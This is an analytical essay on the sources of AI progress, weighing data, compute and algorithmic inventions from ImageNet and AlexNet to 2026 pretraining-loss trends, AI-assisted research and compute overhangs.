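The time trend also leaves out part of what inventions contributed. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer was equivalent to multiplying compute by 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 46, assuming that it lowers the reducible loss by the same percentage at every scale. They note that this may be too low if the transformer also made it possible to use much more compute effectively. Their formula counts the benefit of that extra compute as a contribution from compute, even if developers could not have used it without the transformer.

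## Better data as a third cause

Better training text is one of the factors that Ho and colleagues could not separate from better methods. It is a separate cause from compute and learning algorithms, but on a chart of performance against compute, the gains it produces can look like gains from either.

A language model with one billion parameters might be trained on 20 billion tokens. Doubling the amount of text doubles the training compute, so any improvement looks like a move along the curve. If better text lets the same model and optimizer reach the original test score with 10 billion tokens, the compute halves, and the change looks like an algorithmic shift with a twofold gain. Data can also limit the benefit of more compute, because a network trained for long on few examples overfits.

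### Building ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li, who led the ImageNet project, had earlier built Caltech 101, an image collection small enough for her to check by hand in a few months. In 2007 she set out to cover most of the objects that English has nouns for. She took her categories from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, and aimed for about a thousand images of each, according to Princeton University's *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind*.

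| Collection | Images | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech 101 | 9,144 | 101 |
| PASCAL VOC, 2010 | 19,737 | 20 |
| ImageNet challenge, 2010 | 1,461,406 | 1,000 |
| All of ImageNet, 2014 | 14,197,122 | 21,841 |

The labels also had to be accurate. TinyImages, a 2008 collection, had 80 million pictures, but nobody had checked its labels, and many were wrong. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* describes how Li's team got both size and accuracy. They sent each category's synonyms to several image search engines. The engines returned at most about a thousand pictures per query, so the team got more by adding words from broader categories and translating the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

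People then had to check the results. Li's group calculated that Princeton students would need more than 18 years to do this, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. Workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, finished in two years. Several workers voted on each picture, and harder categories needed more agreement, so "Burmese cat" took more votes than "cat". A later check of 1,500 test images from the contest found five wrong labels.

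ImageNet's large dataset was not enough by itself to produce large gains. Engineered methods won the first two contests, in 2010 and 2011, with over a million training images available. Li wrote that these methods had made only incremental gains, and she began to wonder whether the project had failed.

### AlexNet with fewer images

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained a close relative of AlexNet on Caltech 101, using 30 images per category, about 3,000 in all. It scored 46.5%, while the two leading rival methods scored 81.4% and 84.3%. When they trained the network on ImageNet first and then retrained only the last layer on Caltech 101, it scored 86.5%. A network with tens of millions of parameters was a poor choice for 3,000 images, and a smaller one might have come closer to the rival methods. Still, on the datasets most researchers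 used before ImageNet, a network like AlexNet would have looked like a failure.

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) ran a cleaner test. They trained AlexNet on all 1,000 ImageNet categories but capped the number of images in each. Every run had the same number of training steps, so compute stayed constant while the number of different images fell.

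| Maximum images per category | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1,300 (all) | 55.2% |
| 1,000 | 54.1% |
| 750 | 51.5% |
| 500 | 47.6% |
| 250 | 38.4% |
| 100 | 0.1% |

Going from 1,300 images per category to 250 lowered accuracy by 17 points with no change in compute or method. The accuracy in the last row is no better than guessing because the training run failed, so it doesn't show a true limit. *Learning to Recognize Objects by Retaining other Factors of Variation* (2016) reports a top-5 accuracy of 25.9% for AlexNet with only 40 images per category.

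By a rough estimate, AlexNet needed a little over half of ImageNet to match the best engineered entry of 2012. That entry had a top-5 error of 26.2%, which corresponds to a top-1 accuracy of about 51%, judging by the variants that Zeiler and Fergus tested. AlexNet reached that accuracy with roughly 700 images per category. The conversion is rough, and the AlexNet runs used a shortened training schedule and a single network, while the winning entry combined several. The engineered method would also have lost some accuracy with half the images.

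Later inventions reduced the need for data. *Smooth Loss Functions for Deep Top-k Classification* (2018) trained an 18-layer residual network on parts of ImageNet. With a quarter of the images, the network reached a top-5 accuracy of 82.6%, slightly better than a single AlexNet trained on all of them, and used somewhat less compute by the operation counts given earlier. With a tenth, it reached 71.1%, not far below the best engineered entry of 2012. So a better method could have replaced much of ImageNet, but nobody had that method in 2012. Even a tenth of the contest's images was more than six times as many as PASCAL VOC contained.

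Narrower tasks needed less data. In *Taking a Deeper Look at Pedestrians* (2015), an AlexNet trained only on street video had a miss rate of 27.5% in detecting pedestrians, compared with 24.8% for the best rival detector. Pretraining it on the large ImageNet dataset lowered the rate to 23.3%, slightly better than the rival's.

### More images for engineered methods

ImageNet would have given the networks no special advantage if engineered methods had also kept improving with more images. Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues tested this for object detection (finding where objects are in a picture) in *Do We Need More Training Data?* (2015). They collected about ten times the usual number of training examples for 11 categories. Their detectors matched pictures against templates built from hand-designed features that record the directions of edges.

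Standard software sometimes did worse with more data until its settings were retuned. After that, performance leveled off at around ten templates per category and 100 examples per template. A design that let templates share parts did much better with the same features, so the features were not the limit. But that design also stopped improving at the data sizes then available.

*Context Forest for efficient object detection with large mixture models* (2015) found the same for one car detector, which did only 1% better with the full training set than with a third of it. A second engineered detector kept improving with more data, but remained worse overall. These results concern detection, not the contest's main task, but they make it unlikely that more photographs alone would have made the engineered entries competitive.

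### Model recipes crossed with text collections

For language models, Patel and Han measured the two causes separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one public text collection and one published model recipe, meaning the network design, optimizer, starting weights and training settings. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The first collection, OpenWebText, had about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The last, UltraFineWeb, draws on scrapes of the whole web and uses a trained classifier to pick text likely to improve a model.

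They trained models with different combinations of recipe and text collection at five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, searching each time for the best split between model size and amount of text. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions, because comparing loss would have been unfair when the models had learned from different text. To calculate each gain, they found the smallest budget at which the newer recipe or collection matched the older one's score.

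At 10^19 FLOP, six years of improvements in data reduced the compute needed 12.0-fold, and six years of improvements in recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. The two effects were mostly additive. Across the 49 combinations of recipe and text at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, a formula that added one effect for the recipe and one for the text explained 88% of the variation in scores. Few recipe improvements seem to have depended on a particular kind of text.

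Although the scores were additive, the compute gains did not multiply. When Patel and Han replaced both the recipe and the text, the combined gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, well below the 44-fold that multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 would give. The two gains overlap a great deal in terms of compute, so 12.0 and 3.7 are separate measurements, not shares of one total.

Patel and Han list several reasons for caution, and most of them suggest that the experiment undervalues recipes:

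- The models were too small to show the benefit of inventions that make large runs possible. Other parts of the newer recipes make trained models cheaper to use, which these scores do not measure either.
- Filtering may matter less for large models, which can absorb poor text without much harm. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a long run has to repeat it many times.
- The tests reward a certain kind of text. The Pile, a collection that includes code, patents and scientific papers, did worse than the older OpenWebText. Tests of programming might have reversed that.
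- The results are sensitive to the learning rate. They tuned it at a few model sizes and fitted a rule for the rest, except for OLMo-2, whose developers had published settings for small models. They think the true uncertainty about recipes is larger than their error bars.

Most of the collections were also selected from the same public archive of web pages. Better selection from a fixed stock of text can improve models only up to a limit. The experiment did not test text written by paid experts or by other models.

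### Distillation and synthetic data

In distillation, one model, the student, learns from the outputs of another, the teacher. These outputs can contain more information than ordinary labels. For a picture labeled "cat", a teacher might give 70% to "cat", 25% to "lynx" and 5% to "dog", which also shows what else the picture resembles. A teacher can also label examples that no person has labeled. *Weighted Distillation with Unlabeled Examples* (2022) trained a 50-layer teacher on a tenth of ImageNet's labels. The teacher reached 51.9% accuracy, and an 18-layer student that also learned from its predictions for the remaining images reached 53.6%.

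Synthetic data extends the idea to whole examples. A language model writes explanations, exercises or cleaned-up versions of web pages, and another model trains on them. A model can also train on answers that it reached through long reasoning, so that it learns to give them immediately.

Both techniques cut the student's training compute but not the teacher's. If training the teacher took 100 units of compute and training the student took 3, as with BERT and DistilBERT, the first student required 103 units in total. If the same teacher is used for a hundred students, the average falls to 4 units each. A better learning algorithm would have reduced the teacher's 100 units as well. Distillation is therefore evidence of how little compute others need to follow a leading developer, but very weak evidence of how little the leader could have used to train its model.

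Epoch AI considers synthetic data and distillation the strongest argument that most "algorithmic progress" is really progress in data. But it is not fully convinced, because some studies that tried to exclude models trained with these techniques still found very fast progress.

### What "algorithmic progress" figures mix together

Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the apparent agreement between three estimates is a coincidence, because each measures something different. Epoch AI put the halving time of training compute at about eight months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that methods improve about fourfold a year, which is a halving every six months. The third estimate, from a study, is that the cost of running a model of given quality falls about threefold a year.

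He attributes the first mostly to the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, whose measured gains grew with budgets. He attributes the third mainly to distillation, because small models improve as the largest models they learn from improve. The second puzzles him. A fourfold gain each year would compound to 16,000-fold over seven years, but he estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, have given less than a tenfold gain.

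Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure counts some progress twice. Suppose a company doubles its number of chips, and the new connections between them reduce their usable speed from 60% of the maximum to 40%. If engineers then bring it back to 60%, the company might call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. Multiplying that by the doubling in chips gives a factor of three, but the company is doing only twice as many operations as before.

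As a check, he divides the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 into four guesses:

| Source | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better data | 8 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Software tuned to the hardware | 2.5 |

Byrnes stresses that he has never trained a language model and did not verify these numbers. But Patel and Han later measured two of the factors on different tests and got fairly similar numbers.

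After readers raised good objections, Byrnes increased his estimate from a range of three- to fivefold up to tenfold. One reader had listed more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that Byrnes's main source, Gundlach and colleagues, had not tested. Even tenfold may be too low. The 31-fold speedup that METR analyzed in the NanoGPT race came without any change to the stream of training text, though part of it came from faster code and a dated baseline.

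The same reader cited Gopher, a 2021 model from DeepMind, as evidence that DeepMind had better methods. Gopher matched the score of two public model families from 2023 on a test of everyday reasoning, using about a tenth of their compute. Byrnes replied that Gopher also had about 20 times as much text from books to draw on. Without a training run that keeps the methods the same and swaps the text, either explanation could be right.

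The hardest objection is that better data can't always be separated from better algorithms. A classifier that filters web pages is an algorithm, and so is reinforcement learning, without which a collection of practice problems with checkable answers would be of little use. Another reader argued that synthetic data should count as algorithmic progress whenever a better algorithm produced it, as in AlphaGo Zero's games against itself. The distinction is clearest when the same text can be used with old and new recipes, as in Patel and Han's experiment, but it no longer holds when the method creates the examples.

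The share of progress due to better data also depends on the measure of performance. Ho and colleagues measured loss on fixed collections of text, and Byrnes points out that better training text lowers that loss only a little. Better data is therefore a weak explanation for their 22,000-fold figure, but a much stronger one for gains on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

### Data in the early crossovers

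If data is counted as a separate cause, compute deserves less credit for AlexNet. In runs by Yosinski and colleagues, the same compute produced far less accuracy with fewer images, so much of the improvement over 1990s networks that looks like a move along the scaling curve came from a bigger dataset. The need for data also affects when such a network was likely to appear. Understanding AI argues that LeCun could not have trained one in the early 1990s even with a supercomputer, because collecting the images would have been hugely expensive before web search and Mechanical Turk. Cheaper processors or an earlier invention of ReLUs would not have removed that obstacle.

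Data played a different role in the other early cases. The digit networks of 2010 used the same 60,000 images as their predecessors, so new data cannot explain their record, although stretching and bending those images was an easy way to make more. In speech recognition, large labeled collections made layer-by-layer pretraining unnecessary, so data replaced an invention. In Go, AlphaGo Zero produced all its own training games. Producing them took only compute, and they would have been useless without an algorithm that could learn from self-play, so data was not a separate cause.

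## Whether growing compute produces the inventions

If growing compute produces inventions, as it produced AlphaGo Zero's training games, then the credit that goes to invention belongs indirectly to compute, and the two explanations are not rivals. The argument for this view has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Compute keeps getting cheaper, whatever AI researchers do.
2. The available compute determines which methods are worth trying.
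3. More compute lets researchers test more ideas.
4. Inventions therefore follow the growth of compute, and individual inventors affect only the details and the exact dates.

### Sutton's lesson and Brooks's reply

The best-known statement of the first two premises is *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin. His main reason is the falling cost of computation. Most researchers work as if their computers will never improve, and on a fixed computer, building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to get better results. If computers double in speed every two years, they become less than three times as fast during a three-year project but 32 times as fast in a decade. A method that can use the extra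 compute then overtakes one that relies on built-in knowledge.

Sutton's essay gives advice about which general methods to invent, and does not claim that compute produces them. In his second lesson, he recommends building in only "meta-methods" that can discover the complexity of the world, and leaving out people's own ideas about objects or space. Many of the inventions behind the first victories fit this advice. ReLUs and residual connections contain no knowledge of cats or grammar, but people had to invent them, and they greatly reduced the compute needed for some results.

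Six days later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argues that learned methods still depend on human ingenuity, which has moved from designing features to designing networks and collecting data. His main example is the convolutional network, whose designers built in the assumption that an object remains the same when it moves across a picture. A network that had to learn this from examples would need far more computation. Brooks would therefore judge a method by everything it requires, including the human work.

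Later results give each of them some support. Vision transformers build in much less knowledge of images than convolutional networks do, but they perform about as well after training on billions of pictures, as Sutton would expect. But people designed the transformer and had to work out how to apply it to images.

### Where the cheaper compute came from

The premise that compute gets cheaper regardless of AI research fits the years before 2012 well. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes how researchers in the 1980s and 1990s tried to build special chips for neural networks, which were too expensive to develop without a consumer market. Graphics processors had that market in video games, and in the 2000s researchers adapted them to neural networks. The hardware used to train AlexNet was therefore first developed for reasons unrelated to AI research.

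Since then, most of the growth in training compute has not come from cheaper chips. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, uses an estimate that computing speed per dollar rises about 1.3-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. Over ten years, the first rate gives a 14-fold increase and the second more than a million-fold. Much of the difference comes from higher spending, which companies had a reason to increase because learned methods had begun to work.

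Successful methods also influence the design of chips. Hooker reports that a new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers prefer to build for methods that already have customers. Google's TPUs, for example, speed up the matrix multiplications that neural networks depend on. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for new kinds of hardware before they are widely available, partly to create a market for them. Inventions have therefore helped compute grow, which makes it hard to treat compute as the original cause.

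### Ideas that waited for hardware

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. An ordinary processor runs instructions one after another and moves data to and from memory through a single narrow channel, which matrix multiplication quickly overloads, whereas a graphics processor does many simple multiplications at once. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network to recognize cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors.

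Software mattered too. Until the mid-1990s, the main AI programming languages were LISP and Prolog, which suited systems built from logical rules. Neural network researchers mostly had to write their programs in lower-level languages, and good shared tools became available only in the 2000s.

Hooker overstates when she writes that training deep networks on ordinary processors "simply wasn't possible". LeCun trained a small one on a workstation in 1989, and the largest digit network that Cireşan and colleagues built in 2010 would have taken about six months to train without a graphics card. But a researcher who waits six months for each result cannot try many ideas, and will usually choose a method that gives results sooner.

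The dates show how long some ideas had to wait:

| Idea | Introduced | Early major victory | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1960s, and again in the 1970s and 1980s | Speech recognition, 2010 | More than 20 years after its last reinvention |
| Convolutional networks trained by backpropagation | 1989 | ImageNet, 2012 | 23 years |
| LSTM | 1997 | Translation, 2015 | 18 years |
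| Attention in translation | 2014 | Google's GNMT, 2016 | 2 years |
| Residual connections | 2015 | ImageNet, 2015 | None |
| Transformer | 2017 | Translation, 2017 | None |

The three oldest ideas were invented long before there was enough compute to make them successful, so the later growth of compute cannot have caused their invention, though it helped determine when they succeeded. This contradicts the conclusion that inventions follow compute, but it fits the premise that hardware determines which methods are worth using. Backpropagation was invented repeatedly, which suggests that no single inventor was essential, but this happened when compute was scarce.

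The newer ideas fit the full argument better. Kaiming He and colleagues had enough compute to train networks with 34 layers and more, which is how they discovered that extra depth could make a network worse. They invented residual connections to solve that problem within months. A researcher with a 1989 workstation would not have run into the problem on ImageNet or needed residual connections. But timing alone does not prove that compute was the cause. AlexNet's victory also attracted researchers and money, and a larger field would probably have produced more inventions even on the same machines.

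Hardware can also steer researchers away from good ideas. Hooker's example is the capsule network, which was meant to handle rotated objects better than convolutional networks do. Its unusual operations run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on graphics processors and TPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips designed for transformers may likewise discourage work on alternative language models, such as those based on text diffusion. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether a neglected idea would have succeeded on different hardware. If some would have, compute determines which inventions researchers pursue but does not reliably lead them to the best ones.

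An invention can sometimes remove a mismatch between a type of network and the chips it runs on. LSTMs lost ground partly because they had to process text one token at a time. In 2025, Danieli and colleagues found a way to train similar networks in parallel. The chips had allowed fast training of such networks, but the algorithm for it had been missing.

### How much compute the inventions took

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* states the third premise, that more compute lets researchers run more experiments to check their algorithmic ideas. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calculated how much compute such experiments took. He listed 36 inventions that developers used to pretrain two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and their predecessors. For each, he added up the operations in all the experiments reported in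 the original paper. Where he could, he also recorded the combined speed of the hardware.

| Invention | Year | Operations in the experiments | Hardware speed (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text into tokens | 2015 | 9.0 × 10^18 | 23 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 | 85 |
| ZeRO, which divides a model's training data structures among processors | 2019 | negligible | 50,000 |
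| Rotary position encoding | 2021 | 9.6 × 10^19 | 1,000 |
| Chinchilla rule | 2022 | 1.1 × 10^23 | not given |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 | not given |

About half of the 36 inventions took no more operations than training GPT-2. About half also needed no more hardware than eight H100 processors, the equipment that contestants use in the NanoGPT race. Nine inventions took a negligible number of operations. Most of these were faster ways of doing mathematically identical calculations, so their inventors did not have to train a whole model to check that the results were still good. Some of the nine still needed many processors at once, because a method for coordinating thousands of chips is hard to test on one.

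The transformer brought the largest gain that Gundlach and colleagues found, but of the 27 inventions on their list with a measurable number of operations, only three took fewer operations to develop. The transformer's developers used eight processors whose combined speed was less than a tenth of one H100's.

Even so, the transformer would have been harder to develop a few years earlier. AlexNet's two graphics cards, working at the pace at which they trained AlexNet, would have needed more than two years to run the experiments in the transformer paper. Fifty such cards could have run them in about a month if the work could be divided evenly. In 2012, the experiments would have required a well-funded laboratory rather than a couple of graduate students.

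Other inventions depended on large experiments. The Chinchilla work took about 2,600 times as many operations as the transformer work. Smaller experiments might well have missed the result, because the Chinchilla and Kaplan rules nearly agree at about 10^19 FLOP. In such cases, more compute both speeds up the search for an invention and makes its benefit visible.

Excluding inventions with negligible operations, Barnett finds that the compute used grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). Speed per dollar improved only 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were spending more on experiments as well as benefiting from cheaper chips. The training compute of notable models grew faster, at 4.1-fold a year. If both compute trends are right, the compute behind a typical published invention shrank by almost 40% a year relative to a notable training run.

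The compute researchers used may differ greatly from what they needed. Barnett counts only experiments that appeared in the final papers. He misses failed ideas, early trials and often the later work that confirmed an invention at large scale, so the true total is higher than his count. But researchers with less compute might have stopped unpromising runs sooner or tested smaller models. In his data, laboratories with more hardware ran larger experiments, perhaps because the inventions required them or perhaps only because the hardware was available. He also leaves out reinforcement learning and unpublished inventions at companies such as OpenAI and Google.

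In the NanoGPT race, the hardware stays fixed, but each improvement shortens the next experiment. Once contestants had made training 31 times faster, the same machine could complete about 31 times as many runs in a day. Better methods can therefore allow more experiments, just as extra chips can. *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* cautions that the list of records leaves out failed attempts.

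Gundlach and colleagues suggest another way compute could drive progress. The transformer's measured advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, so the yearly rise in efficiency may reflect the steady growth of compute more than a steady supply of discoveries. This supports giving compute more of the credit for measured progress, but it concerns the value of existing inventions and does not show that compute produced the transformer.

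### OpenAI's loss record

Compute could produce inventions much more directly if AI systems did the research. A company could then use the same chips to run experiments and to run models that propose some of the changes, write the code and examine the results.

In November 2026, OpenAI published data that some people read as a sign that growing compute produces the inventions. In the post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that tracking how well models predict text is the key to understanding progress in AI. The post gives the pretraining loss of 13 models on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code kept out of training. The reported loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. At these values, the models gave the correct next token a typical probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%.

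Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The speedup is between fourfold and tenfold, depending on how METR fits the trend, according to an article on the Swedish news site Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

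An unchanged method would normally produce a slowdown. If loss follows the power law introduced earlier and compute grows by a factor of g each year, then

yearly fall in loss ≈ a × (loss − floor) × ln g

As the loss approaches its floor, the same growth in compute lowers it by less each year. For the loss to fall 7.1 times as fast with the same method, ln g would have to be at least 7.1 times as large. If OpenAI had previously increased its pretraining compute fourfold a year, it would now have to increase it about 19,000-fold a year, which is impossible. If it had increased compute only 1.3-fold a year, growth of about 6.4-fold a year would be enough.

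Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would help separate the effect of invention from that of larger training runs. A different mix of training text could also have contributed, since a model trained on more code should predict code better.

### Delayed research or AI research?

A less dramatic explanation is that several delayed improvements arrived together. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum post, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as the result of two years of research. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used compute that it previously had no method to exploit.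 The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would have been long enough for a few overlapping training runs of increasing size. gw does not claim to be certain of this explanation, but considers it the one that any alternative has to beat.

The record fits this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell sharply from GPT-5.3 onward. The chart shows when models came out, not when researchers had the ideas behind them, so a steady series of inventions would look like a sudden burst if OpenAI first combined them in a large model in 2026.

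If OpenAI was using up a backlog, the fall in loss should slow once the backlog is gone, whereas it should continue or speed up if AI systems are producing new methods. Pachocki suggests that many fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come in quick succession as soon as 2027. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that AI itself would contribute to those discoveries. Pachocki's forecast concerns possible future advances, so it is not evidence that AI caused the change in 2026.

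Measurement problems might explain part of the bend. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artifact, according to Mowshowitz, who doubts it. OpenAI acknowledges that the test collection is small. OpenAI's models have also split text into tokens differently, which can change the average loss per token even if a model predicts the text equally well.

Another puzzle is that the two broad indexes of capability, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no matching break. Techkoll describes a possible explanation from three METR researchers, who think models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, for example to reason through a problem. Progress in that skill can raise test scores while the loss barely changes, and OpenAI's models have relied on this skill and on lower loss to different degrees over time. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the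 same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. OpenAI was therefore still producing inventions in the years when its loss hardly moved.

Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. According to Techkoll, METR thinks part of the contrast may come from the earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat and Anthropic's kept falling. This is another reason to suspect that OpenAI was partly catching up.

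### AI's effect on research at Anthropic

In a report of November 5, 2026, METR studied AI's effect on research more directly by examining Anthropic's internal data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, compute and unreleased models, and by interviewing staff. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing.

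If progress doubled and AI caused more than half of the increase, AI alone made progress more than 1.5 times as fast. At the lower end of METR's interval, the same reasoning gives a factor of just over 1.15. But the estimate measures how fast capabilities improve, and either larger training runs or new methods can speed that up.

Outsiders cannot check the main evidence, because Anthropic had much of it removed from the public version. The remaining evidence relies heavily on Anthropic's own capability index, on which METR found a 1.9-fold acceleration. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence that AI caused the acceleration.

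An earlier acceleration shows why the cause is uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time laboratories turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist observes that this acceleration was mainly at OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed a similar acceleration only in late 2025. Few people credited AI assistants for the first acceleration, since the assistants were not yet good enough, so the second might be the result of the same change in training, made later at another company.

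Model size is another possible explanation. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its new and larger family of models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. This fits the data quite well. METR had already rejected the jump as the full explanation, and dprkay agrees that some acceleration remains. But if part of the gain came from building a larger model, that part was a move along the scaling curve and needed no AI researcher.

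### How much of the argument holds

The best-supported premise is that the available compute affects which methods are worth trying. It explains why neural networks lost for decades to methods that suited ordinary processors. The premise that compute gets cheaper regardless of AI research was sound until about 2012, but most of the growth in compute since then came from spending that successful inventions encouraged. More compute clearly allows more experiments, and it was probably essential for findings such as the Chinchilla rule, but a lack of compute was much less of a constraint on inventing the transformer.

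Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because the premises leave out the person or program that has the idea. Cheaper experiments make it more likely that someone will find a useful method, but they don't determine when. Without a better method, a laboratory with plenty of chips can only move along its existing scaling curve.

AI systems that do research would fill that gap if they could turn compute into ideas as well as test results. METR's estimate suggests that this has begun at Anthropic, but the public evidence does not separate their contribution from that of larger models and reinforcement learning. People came up with all the ideas behind the victories of 2009 to 2017, and some of those ideas were decades older than the chips that made them work.

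## Compute and algorithmic overhangs

Powerful chips can exist for years before anyone has a method that uses them well, just as an idea can exist before the hardware it needs. In either case, progress can be sudden when the missing part arrives, because the other is already in place.

### Two terms with unsettled meanings

A compute overhang is existing compute that a new or newly permitted method could use immediately. An algorithmic overhang is a set of known but unused improvements in method that developers could apply as soon as they get the compute or permission.

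Writers use these terms inconsistently. The LessWrong post *Prediction we are in an algorithmic overhang* used "algorithmic overhang" to mean that hardware had run ahead of algorithms, which most people would call a hardware or compute overhang. When readers objected, the author accepted the phrase "hardware-ahead-of-algorithms overhang". AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, defines a hardware overhang as a large quantity of hardware that people can divert to running powerful AI as soon as the software exists. Its later essay *Cruxes for overhang* uses "overhang" alone for how far leading laboratories could quickly raise capabilities if they wanted to and were allowed to.

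It matters that the overhang is defined in terms of running a model, because training one takes far more compute. If training takes three times as many operations per token as running, chips that trained a model on 10 trillion tokens in 100 days could afterward process up to 300 billion tokens a day with it, though somewhat fewer in practice. The overhang would then allow many copies of the model to run at once, but it would not make the model better.

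### How large the jump is

Suppose the last model took 10^18 FLOP to train and 10^20 FLOP are now available. If progress comes only from moving along the curve, there must be a reason developers haven't already used the spare compute. Perhaps a law forbade it, or the chips were being used for other work. A jump then requires a sudden release of compute.

If a new method shifts the curve, developers can apply it to all the available compute at once. The table compares a tenfold parallel shift with the steeper method from the earlier two-exponent example, which also gives a tenfold gain over an old run of 10^18 FLOP. The losses are based on the same invented curve as before, with a floor of 1.0 and a loss of 3.0 for the last model.

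| Method | Growth in effective compute, using 10^18 FLOP | Growth in effective compute, using 10^20 FLOP | Loss with 10^20 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | none | 100-fold | 2.26 |
| Tenfold parallel shift | 10-fold | 1,000-fold | 2.00 |
| Steeper method | 16-fold | about 4,000-fold | 1.87 |

If effective compute normally grew fourfold a year, the 1,000-fold jump would equal five years of progress and the 4,000-fold jump six.

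A parallel shift multiplies every developer's effective compute by 10, so the ratios between developers stay the same. The steeper method gives larger gains to developers with more compute. It multiplies effective compute by 10 for a developer with 10^17 FLOP and by 40 for one with 10^20 FLOP, which widens a 1,000-fold lead to 4,000-fold.

The same curves can produce an algorithmic overhang. At 10^12 FLOP the two methods perform equally well, so a developer limited to that amount has no reason to switch. If the limit rises to 10^18 FLOP, knowing the steeper method gives an immediate 16-fold advantage. On one account, both overhangs contributed to the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026, when the company applied two years of accumulated research to compute it had not been able to exploit.

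### AlexNet on older graphics cards

AlexNet trained on two GeForce GTX 580 cards, which Nvidia released in November 2010. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* gives AlexNet's training compute as 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, which implies that the cards ran at about 30% of their top speed for five and a half days.

Nvidia's GeForce 8800 GTX had gone on sale four years earlier for about $600. Its peak speed was 4.6 times lower, and from 2007 Nvidia's CUDA software let programmers use it for general calculations. The next table assumes that every network runs at the same fraction of a card's peak speed. The last row uses the 40-fold speed-up that Cireşan and colleagues measured on their graphics card.

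| Hardware | AlexNet, 2012 | GoogLeNet, 2014 | EfficientNet-b0, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cards from 2010 | 5.5 days | 1.3 days | 3 hours |
| Two cards from 2006 | 25 days | 6 days | 14 hours |
| One ordinary processor, about 2010 | 440 days | 100 days | 10 days |

The times in the two newer columns are for reaching AlexNet's accuracy. They are probably too short, because sparse networks such as EfficientNet use graphics cards less efficiently. Memory was also an obstacle, because the 2006 card had 768 megabytes, a quarter of what each of AlexNet's cards had. An unmodified AlexNet would have needed about eight of the 2006 cards. Eight cost about $4,800, which a university laboratory could afford.

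The hardware for 2012-level image recognition was on sale by about 2007, but the first ImageNet contest was not held until 2010, and other carefully labeled collections were far too small. The usable compute overhang therefore probably lasted two or three years, and exploiting it before 2012 would have required ReLUs, dropout or some substitute.

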